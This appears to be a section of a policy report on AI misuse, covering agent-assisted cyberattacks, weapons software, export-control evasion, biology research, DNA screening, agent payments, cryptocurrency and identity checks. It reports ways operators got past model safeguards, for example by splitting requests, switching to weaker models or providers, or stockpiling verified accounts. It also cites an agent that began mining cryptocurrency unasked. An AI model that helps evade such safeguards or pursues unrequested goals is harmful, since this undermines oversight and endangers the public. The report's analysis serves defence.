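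Outside evidence best supports the claim that agents now carry out real intrusions, quickly and with familiar techniques. The Mexican files show this in detail. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) relays Microsoft's account of an AI-assisted attack on an internet provider, in which the intruder took over three servers within 13 minutes and reached subscriber records. Neither case reveals how long the same attacker would have needed without AI. Little independent evidence supports Anthropic's claims about the exact share of the work its model did or about which governments were involved.

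Governments have started to report cases of their own. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), the Swiss authorities have confirmed their first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. This report is valuable because it comes from a country with no AI model to sell, but four in five can't be treated as a success rate, because victims are much more likely to investigate an attack that got in than one that failed.

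## Physical harm: goods, laboratories and practical skill

An agent that fails to break into a network can try again within seconds, and copying a working program costs nothing. Physical work is slower and more expensive because somebody has to buy the materials, set up the equipment and run each test, and a second rocket costs about as much as the first.

Cheap computation does less to increase the number of attempts when each one requires a physical test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each test of a device uses $20,000 of materials and labour and $200 of tokens. Free computation would cut the cost of a test by only about 1%. Tests also take time. If each takes two weeks and has a 1% chance of success, an operator who tests for a year has about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas an agent that made 1,000 independent attempts at the same odds would almost certainly succeed.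 The operator could run several workshops at once, but each needs premises, equipment and people who might reveal the plan.

Failures also take longer to explain in a laboratory than in software. A program usually returns an error message, but an experiment may fail because the plan was wrong, a material was impure or somebody's hand slipped, and these failures can look the same. A model can use only what somebody measures and reports to it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026 with a test of 100 routine tasks, treats failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as a normal part of laboratory work.

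Agents are still unreliable at finding things out by experiment. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of 35 experimental tasks. Of the tasks where the agent also had to decide what to try, how often and when to stop, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 30% and GPT-6 Astra on 10%. Yet GPT-6 Astra had broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network on every completed run.

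This protection is uneven. Modern weapons contain a lot of software, which an agent can write and an operator can copy onto every device they manage to build. An infectious disease spreads on its own, so a single successful attempt could cause enormous harm even if attempts are rare.

### Weapons that depend on software

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes four operations that used Claude to develop software for weapons. The people involved already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it.

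A group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and a family of other missiles. It used Claude's coding agent in place of the engineers who would normally write the guidance software. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, each with a job such as writing code, doing research or reviewing another copy's work. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests.

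The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, the group asked Claude why. Agents had done much of the programming, but the group still needed a rocket, somewhere to launch it and a real flight to learn whether the software worked. Anthropic could see only part of the programme, but has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. The bans probably did not stop the work, because the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

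A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, set out to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. Claude wrote and tested the code. The team supplied the circuit boards and rented computing power to train a system for recognising targets. It tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real boards, but Anthropic does not report a flight. The team said it had Russian state funding, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts linked to the team were used only for ordinary freelance work, so most would have looked harmless.

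AI could do more of the work in two Chinese cases, where the product was a document or a program. One person used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval weapon, and had it criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer would. Another developed 12 versions of a program for planning attacks on air defences, and changed its default scenario to targets in Taiwan. Neither had to build anything physical to finish the task, but it would still take a manufacturer to produce the weapon and an air force to carry out the attacks.

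The share of weapons work that AI can do may grow. In Anthropic's tests, models have made steady progress on simulated tasks, such as engineering a drone to hit a moving target. Simulations leave out late deliveries and broken parts, so progress on real weapons will probably be slower.

### Buying goods under export controls

Export controls are meant to keep equipment and materials away from foreign weapons programmes. A government lists sensitive goods, including *dual-use* goods that have both civilian and military uses, and sellers need a licence to send them abroad. Officials can ask who the customer is and what the goods are for, and they can refuse the licence. Sanctions can ban sales to a country or company altogether.

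The Russian buyer who automated most of a procurement clerk's job was trying to get round such controls. The buyer claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and was looking for goods that European suppliers could not sell directly to Russia. Claude searched for sellers and intermediaries in other countries and drafted enquiries in three languages, concealing the real customer. It also worked with agents that could use a web browser to collect prices for roughly 40 items per tender and keep the records up to date.

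The buyer already had an employer and, by their own account, contracts with Russian government and defence customers. Some of the work was unrelated to weapons, such as a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit. Anthropic says procurement of this kind is particularly hard to spot because a request for a quotation or a list of suppliers looks ordinary. But in reports to the director, the buyer openly described the arrangements as a way round European controls.

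The controls still had an effect. The buyer needed intermediaries, who would each add a mark-up, and used Claude to calculate the total cost. AI made the paperwork easier, but it could not remove the mark-ups or guarantee that a shipment would clear customs. The buyer described one order as already shipped, but Anthropic does not establish which goods arrived or whether any ended up in a weapon.

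Export controls depend on officials who can investigate suspicious sales. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) treats these controls and screening DNA orders as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch. It warns that the authorities lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep pace as the work becomes technically easier.

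### Working scientists and uncertain intent

Anthropic also describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. It does not claim that any of them intended harm. Those who studied viruses appear to have had what a beginner would find hardest to get, such as a specialised laboratory or samples.

In one case, a *classifier*, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones, stopped a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was planned for a military institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company did not know whether anyone meant to make a weapon.

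The request came through an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. For requests that Claude would refuse, the platform also began using other companies' models with looser safeguards. A company's classifier can protect only its own models, so a determined customer can still go elsewhere.

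In another case, a researcher planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges were with models from its weakest class. Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model could have given. The research was at a very early stage.

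The classifiers let much of the other work through. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research with live viruses at a high-containment laboratory. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on toxins, mostly with medical aims. One told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in official progress reports, which is suspicious but doesn't prove a harmful purpose.

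Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It was unlikely to tell the intent behind new research, because a medical researcher and a weapons programme may ask for the same analysis. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic has concluded that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

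The cases are weak evidence that an attack is approaching, and Anthropic does not present them as evidence of one. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that some state-backed scientists want these models enough to evade the restrictions on them, but not how much faster the research went. Outsiders can't investigate because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

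The physician Gounder (2026) objects in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked the five conversations voluntarily and that no legal safeguards exist. Her account makes the blocking sound more complete than it was, since much of the work went ahead, but she is right that the public was relying on a company's choice.

Governments can also restrict the research itself. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, on the principles behind a policy issued in July. The policy treats some research as too risky to pursue and makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing the rest. Such rules can restrain a laboratory that depends on government money or approval, but are unlikely to restrain a hostile state or a group working in secret.

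### Can AI teach laboratory skill?

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed partly because its head lacked practical experience. Much of what people learn through practice is *tacit knowledge*, which is hard to write down. AI models have plenty of written knowledge. In early 2025, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. This result does not establish whether a beginner could do the work by following a model's advice.

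Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no teaching in laboratory work, and could repeat a task as often as they liked.

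| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a modest disadvantage to a considerable benefit, but it makes a fivefold benefit unlikely for the models of mid-2025. The AI users also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

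The trial was in some ways easier than a secret project because the participants had a stocked laboratory, models without safety classifiers and no reason to fear the police. But they worked only four hours a day and had no teacher, while a well-funded operator could rent more laboratory time and hire an instructor.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work. It compares the laboratory trial with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

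A later analysis of the trial's records complicates this contrast, because some of the laboratory failures began with bad advice from the AI. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined one task in which participants had to choose materials before doing the hands-on work. In the original records, 56 AI users were counted as requesting the right materials and only 12 completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

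Among people with a workable plan, the success rate was therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The higher rate may overstate how well beginners in general would do, since people who planned well may also have worked more carefully. Even so, the models' mistakes explain some of what had looked like a lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. A new trial might well find more uplift, but we can't tell from these improvements how much more.

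Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a poor security strategy, because some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. That is a good reason not to rely on inexperience alone, but skill still matters, since most of the people in the trial failed at the core tasks even with a laboratory provided.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood. These are informed guesses about an event with few precedents, but doubling the likelihood of an outbreak that could kill millions of people would be a large increase in risk.

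### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies. Before filling an order, the company can check whether the sequence is linked to a dangerous organism or toxin, and whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for it. These checks are valuable because a model can design a sequence, but somebody still has to make the physical DNA.

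Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary for years. In 2024 the government required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening framework. An executive order of May 2025 then directed agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In January 2026 companies selling synthetic DNA still had no general duty to screen orders, according to ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group.

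The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the rules and test the screening systems, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

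The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. It doesn't cover purchases by privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, although a supplier may choose to screen everybody. NTI points out that a future administration could change the policy, and that NIST's duties depend on funding.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified compliance real progress, but doubted whether NIST would have the funds to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers.

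Congress could make that a legal duty. Both chambers have bipartisan bills, which will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* summarises the Senate bill, which would require suppliers to screen orders, verify customers and undergo audits. Fines could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation.

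Much of the industry supports mandatory screening, which is unusual for a new regulation. Senator Tom Cotton's office lists several DNA makers among the supporters of the Senate bill he sponsors. An open letter in June also called for mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the letter's signatories included leaders of DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Companies that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to support a law, because it would impose the same cost on competitors that do not screen.

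DNA suppliers sell across borders, so a national law covers only part of the market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks US rules could spread screening further without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep their American customers.

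Good measurements of how many suppliers screen, and how well, are hard to find. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets don't show how close the industry is to meeting them. Sentinel Bio also wants published information to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't identify the weakest supplier. That is sensible, but the public may then have to judge screening from overall results, without seeing how each company performed.

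Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one of many tools. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would reduce the harm from an outbreak, whether natural or man-made.

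## Payments: how agents spend and where money can be stopped

Malicious operators need a way to pay for the equipment they buy, the workers they hire and the computing power they rent, and a way to collect any money they steal or extort. Banks, card networks and cryptocurrency exchanges can interrupt many of these payments by refusing a customer, blocking a transfer or holding the money. Payment companies have begun to let agents pay on a user's behalf. Their safeguards for these payments are useful, but they serve a different purpose from the controls that stop criminals.

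### An agent's card payment, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for proving what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant check that the program visiting its website is an agent Visa has approved. Both rely on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone with the matching public key can check.

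Suppose a user wants an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. If the merchant and the card company use both protocols, the purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The user proves their identity to the bank that issued the card. Visa also has them create a passkey, a secret key on their own device with which they approve later instructions.
2. The user signs a *mandate*, a limited permission for the agent to spend. The agent drafts it, and a separate screen shows the user the conditions. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate* rules, these can limit the merchants, the size of a payment, the total budget and the expiry date.
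3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs it. The agent then signs a final mandate for that exact cart.
4. The agent sends the mandate to the company that holds the card details, which checks it and returns a *payment token*. This is a substitute for the card number and has nothing to do with the tokens that measure a model's text. In Visa's system, the agent gets payment details for one merchant and one amount.
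5. The merchant checks the cart against the mandate. It also uses the agent's public key to confirm that the request is authentic and unaltered, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains.
6. The card network and the issuing bank score the payment for risk and approve it, decline it or ask the user to confirm. According to PayPal, they use their standard risk models together with information from the mandate.

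AP2's *Flow Examples* divides the mandate into two linked documents. The merchant receives one that lists what the agent may buy, and the payment companies receive one that sets out how it may pay. The link is a *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents of the cart. Changing a single ticket changes the code, so an agent can't get approval for one cart and then pay for another. If the user is available when the cart is ready, they approve it directly and the agent doesn't need permission in advance.

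The screen in step 2 has to run on conventional software, not on a language model, because the agent itself is "a potential attacker", according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. The agent may have misread the request, or a malicious web page may have fed it new instructions.

### Few agents pay for anything yet

Visa launched its protocol in October 2025 with the internet company Cloudflare. Late that year, Visa had completed only hundreds of controlled transactions, but one of its executives predicted that agents would complete purchases for people in 2026 (BetaNews, *Visa says AI agents will complete shopping purchases for you in 2026*). In July 2026, Visa announced purchases at independent European merchants, with more than 30 card issuers taking part (Visa, 2026).

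Agent payment volumes are still tiny. According to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026), Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners by late October, but its chief executive expected agent payments to remain "very small" compared with the rest of the business over the next four quarters. Visa did not disclose how many of its 281 billion yearly transactions agents made. In research that Mastercard cited in July, agents accounted for 0.4% of online shopping transactions and 0.2% of their value, so the average agent purchase was about half the value of an ordinary one.

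AP2 seems to be further behind. In April 2026, Google added support for payments with no human present and gave the protocol to an industry standards body, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. On its *AP2* page, Lumar, a company that tests websites, rated adoption in late July as "early pilots" with a flat trend.

The sixth step is also less developed than the rules suggest. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, banks and card networks don't routinely share information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is working on a way to share it. Until that exists, a bank will often have to score an agent's payment without seeing the mandate.

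### What a mandate can't stop

All these checks establish whether the agent is doing what the user approved. They protect an honest user from an agent that buys the wrong thing, overspends or falls for a trick. AP2's guiding principles make the user "the ultimate authority". If that user intends harm, an agent that follows the mandate will pass every check. Somebody buying equipment for a weapon can name the merchant, set a generous budget and sign the mandate. A spending cap doesn't restrain them either, because they set it and can raise it.

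Mandates make some crimes harder. A thief with a stolen card number would also have to pass the issuer's identity check before an agent could use the card. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes mandates as "a durable record of consent", so an operator who signed one would struggle to blame the agent afterwards. Visa also requires companies that provide agents to register under their legal name and identify their business. Visa therefore knows which company provides an agent, but a criminal may be an ordinary customer of a respectable company.

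AP2's privacy rules let each party see only what it needs. A merchant can check one order without learning what else the user has asked for, so it sees too little to recognise a harmful plan. The bank sees every payment from the account and is better placed to notice a pattern, even if it doesn't know what each payment bought.

### How banks deal with a criminal customer

Before opening an account, a bank runs an *identity check* to establish who the customer is and, if the customer is a company, who really owns it. The check can't reveal what a new customer intends, and somebody with a clean record will pass. It is mainly useful later, when investigators need a name or the bank wants to keep out a customer it has already banned. AI companies have begun to use similar checks for the same reasons.

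Once the account is open, *transaction monitoring* compares payments with the customer's past behaviour and with known patterns of crime. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. In a February paper on online fraud, FATF (2026) described banks and government agencies that use machine learning to find unusual transactions.

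Crime is rare among ordinary payments, so software that looks for it can flag far more honest payments than criminal ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 payments in a million are criminal, and that the software catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag about 10,090 payments, and fewer than one in a hundred of those will be criminal. The bank can't freeze them all, so it may ask customers to confirm. That works well if a thief has taken over the account, but a customer who is the criminal will simply confirm the payment.

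Agents may make fraud harder to detect. They can buy quickly, at any hour and from unfamiliar shops, which would look suspicious in a person. Visa warns that merchants' defences against bots can already block legitimate agents by mistake. As more honest customers use agents, machine-like speed will probably become a weaker sign of fraud.

If the bank's staff suspect a crime, they send a *suspicious-activity report* to a national financial intelligence unit, normally without telling the customer. The unit can combine reports from several banks, each of which may have seen only a few unremarkable transfers. A report doesn't stop the money by itself, so it is more useful against months of purchases for a weapon than against a fraud whose proceeds go abroad almost immediately.

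An *account freeze* stops the customer from moving money while investigators work out whose it is. FATF's revised standards require countries to have powers to suspend payments or freeze funds, and to confiscate criminal money without a conviction. Those powers matter when the operator is abroad or unidentified. FATF also recommends *confirmation of payee*, in which the payer's bank checks that the name on the receiving account matches the one the payer entered. This can stop a fraud before any money leaves the payer's account.

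Freezes can make an operation unprofitable, as well as punish the operator afterwards. In the worked example near the start, an operator with no quota who kept the full $10 that victims lost per attempt broke even when each AI account cost $9,000. If banks stopped or recovered half of that money, the break-even price would fall to $4,000. If they stopped or recovered 90%, each attempt would bring in $1, just enough to cover the computation, and the operator could not profit even if new accounts were free. Good payment controls can therefore make up for weak checks on AI accounts, at least against operators who want money.

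### Agents with cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency user doesn't need a bank's approval. A *blockchain*, a ledger that many computers copy and update together, records the payments. Anyone can create a *wallet*, which holds the secret keys for moving funds. An agent can use a wallet, and it can also use the *smart contracts* that many blockchains run, which are programs that hold money and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met.

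*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that this access creates kinds of harm that giving an agent a bank account would not. No single institution can halt a transfer on the blockchain, and usually nobody can reverse it. The ledger identifies people only by addresses, which are strings of characters. Strangers can also do business without trusting each other, because a smart contract pays out even if the buyer changes their mind.

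In Marino and Juels's main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The authorities may be unable to remove the contract, which could keep taking victims' money after the agent has stopped running. Investigators may not be able to tell which agent created it, or whether a person did. Marino and Juels add that the agent could put the proceeds into another contract that offers a reward for a crime, and that somebody might be more willing to commit the crime because the payment is automatic.

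This is an argument about what could happen, and the incidents Marino and Juels cite don't show deliberate misuse by an operator. One agent meant to tip somebody $100 but sent cryptocurrency worth $450,000. An attacker got another to send them $100,000. A third, which researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were developing, started mining cryptocurrency without anyone asking it to.

Marino and Juels consider the objection that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes, now carried out by agents. They reply that agents can work at large scale, make mistakes and pursue goals of their own along the way. For deliberate misuse, only the scale clearly matters, since the operator supplies the harmful goal and does not benefit from the mistakes. Criminals could also use wallets before agents existed. The danger of automatic rewards is limited in practice because the contract needs reliable confirmation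 that the crime took place, which is much easier to get for an event on the blockchain than for one in the physical world.

Several of the proposed remedies have the same weakness as mandates. Spending limits, a second signature from a human and a switch that disables a contract would all help an honest user whose agent goes wrong, but a malicious operator would leave them out. The proposals that could work against a malicious operator depend on somebody else, such as an exchange that monitors transactions or a company that can freeze funds.

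Agents' cryptocurrency payments were still small in early 2026. The best-known system for them, x402, lets websites charge software directly. Visa, working with the data company Artemis, counted about $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, after removing test activity and sham trades. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to about 14 cents. Either way, most of these payments are far too small for any one of them to fund a serious operation on its own.

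### Where cryptocurrency can still be stopped

The ledger hides people's names but publicly records the amount and addresses of each payment, and these records are hard to erase. If investigators connect an address with a person, they can see everything that address has sent or received. Bank records are more private, and police usually need the bank's cooperation to see them.

Investigators often make that connection at an exchange, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An exchange that checks identity knows which customer used which address, and can refuse a withdrawal or answer a request from the police. Marino and Juels accept that exchanges weaken their argument, but point out that some enforce the rules poorly and others operate from countries with few rules.

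*Stablecoins* offer another opportunity to stop money. These cryptocurrencies aim to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar, and many are issued by a company that can block an address or freeze the coins in it. In its July update on cryptocurrency regulation, FATF (2026) reported that most of the illicit activity identified on blockchains now involves stablecoins. Companies may therefore be able to freeze much of the known criminal money, although criminals who use other cryptocurrencies may be harder to identify.

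FATF says misuse of stablecoins is still increasing, so freezing evidently hasn't put criminals off using them. But it seems to worry some of them. The update describes a financial conglomerate with links to criminal networks that was developing its own stablecoin to resist freezing and seizure. Such a coin would be of limited use unless exchanges and merchants outside the network accepted it.

### Rules that vary by country

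These controls work only where somebody enforces them. FATF's *Travel Rule* requires cryptocurrency businesses to send identifying information about the payer and the recipient with each transfer, much as banks do. By July 2026, 83% of the jurisdictions that FATF surveyed had passed laws to implement it, up from 73% a year earlier. Many were not yet supervising compliance effectively, and offshore businesses remained a problem.

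The gap is much wider in *decentralised finance*, where smart contracts provide services such as lending and currency exchange. FATF (2026) reported later in July that 132 of 143 jurisdictions had not applied its standards to these services. Only two of 142 had licensed or registered such a service. The money held in decentralised finance grew from about $47 billion in May 2023 to $87 billion in May 2026.

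FATF found that people often keep control of decentralised services through administrative powers, or by holding many of the votes on how the services are run. The 20 largest services account for more than 70% of all activity. A regulator could therefore cover most of the market by overseeing those 20 rather than thousands of small projects, provided they have somebody it can hold responsible.

Criminal services can be concentrated as well. FATF describes a Cambodia-based conglomerate that laundered at least $4 billion for organised fraud and North Korean hackers between 2021 and 2025. Closing a business like this could disrupt many operations at once. The same was true of the few banks that once handled most payments for spam. The length of the disruption would depend on how quickly customers found a replacement.

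### How much money is stopped, and how much AI adds

The largest figure for money stopped comes from Visa, which has a commercial interest in the claim. Visa says its AI systems blocked roughly $40 billion of fraud in a year, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, and it now applies the same models to agents' payments. The amount blocked can exceed the money saved. If a thief tries to spend $1,000 ten times with one stolen card, a network could count $10,000 as blocked, even if the card's limit was $2,000. The total also leaves out fraudulent payments that got through, so it can't show what share of fraud Visa stops.

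Police cases have the opposite limitation, because reports often include the amount of money involved but not the amount recovered. In June 2025, Spain's Guardia Civil broke up an investment fraud operation that had allegedly laundered about €460 million from more than 5,000 victims, an average of up to €92,000 each. FATF's summary of the case doesn't include how much the victims got back, although seizing the money matters far more to them than an arrest.

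AI's contribution to fraud is similarly hard to measure in money. FATF says the misuse of AI in cryptocurrency crime is "growing at scale", and mentions fake video and audio, invented identities and recruitment scams. Its February announcement reports that online fraud cases in Singapore rose by 61% in two years and that fraud makes up more than 40% of all crime in the United Kingdom. Neither figure separates AI from other causes, such as the spread of scam centres. Proceeds also may not rise at the same rate as cases, particularly if cheaper attempts lead criminals to pursue smaller sums.

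Invented identities are the most troubling item on FATF's list because they undermine the identity check that the other checks depend on. A bank that freezes an account held under an invented identity may save the money, but it learns little about who opened the account and can't easily recognise them next time.

A few very large thefts can also account for most of the money lost. FATF reports that two attacks on decentralised finance platforms in April 2026, both linked to North Korea, took more than $570 million. That was about 76% of the year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks, presumably up to the time of the report.

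## Identity checks on AI accounts and agents

AI companies have adopted identity checks from banks, but they use them far less. Most people can open a chatbot account without showing an identity document. Anthropic and OpenAI ask for one mainly when an account looks suspicious or when its owner wants a capability that could do serious harm.

### What a check can achieve

An identity check makes a banned account more expensive to replace, because the operator needs a new identity as well as the little that an unchecked account requires, such as a new email address. Google once found underground web accounts priced at 17 cents each. If a company closed 5,000 of an operator's accounts, replacing them at that price would cost $850. If each replacement also needed a false identity, at a made-up price of $100, the total would be about $500,000. Few criminals could afford that, though a large company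 or a state could.

A limit on reusing documents has a similar effect. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced checks on organisations that build on its models. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, Singh reported in Business Standard, so an operator who wanted 100 verified organisations at once would have needed 100 documents. The limit also affected honest people who ran several businesses, as a developer complained in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on the company's forum.

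Checks can also link accounts. If two accounts use the same passport or face, banning one can lead the company to the other. In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research firm Forrester expects this benefit and some deterrence. A fraudster who lives where the police might act has good reason not to hand over a real passport, but a state hacker has much less to fear from being traced. An AI company's identity check, like a bank's, can't reveal a new customer's intentions.

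An operator can also use an account that somebody else has verified. Anthropic reports that the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies got past identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces and kept a stock of verified accounts for later use. Companies therefore also have to protect accounts after verifying them.

### Who has to show a document

Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026. According to its page *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities, during a routine check of the service, or for other safety and legal reasons. An individual must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Anyone verifying for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

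On 8 July, Anthropic added this data to the privacy policy for its consumer plans. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the change does not cover its business plans or developer platform. The company can use a separate business check on organisations. A spokesperson said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The company presented the check as a way for them to appeal. But according to Anthropic's September report, people whose accounts show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can lose access if they do not verify their identity.

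OpenAI also checks identity selectively. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, it occasionally asks ordinary users for a government ID and allows no exceptions. Organisations that build on its models may need to verify the business, a person's identity or both before they can use some models and features, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*.

When a company checks identity documents only for suspicious accounts, the share of fraudulent accounts it stops depends heavily on how many it flags. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it flags one in five fraudulent accounts and the check stops nine in ten of those, or 18% of all fraudulent accounts. A perfect check would raise this only to 20%, while flagging twice as many fraudulent accounts would raise it to 36%.

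### Trusted access to dangerous capabilities

A *trusted-access programme* gives approved users capabilities that an AI company withholds from everyone else. OpenAI announced its cybersecurity programme in February 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, and now calls it Daybreak. It has two main levels, Blue and Red.

| Access at OpenAI | Who can get it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with the usual safeguards |
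| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive security work on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with some exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | A stronger specialised model, released in November 2026 |

An individual applying for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check connects a real person to the account, while the key makes the account much harder to steal. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell their access or pass it on to customers, and says that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee approval. Money alone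 is therefore not enough to get access directly, though a rich operator might still look for an insider.

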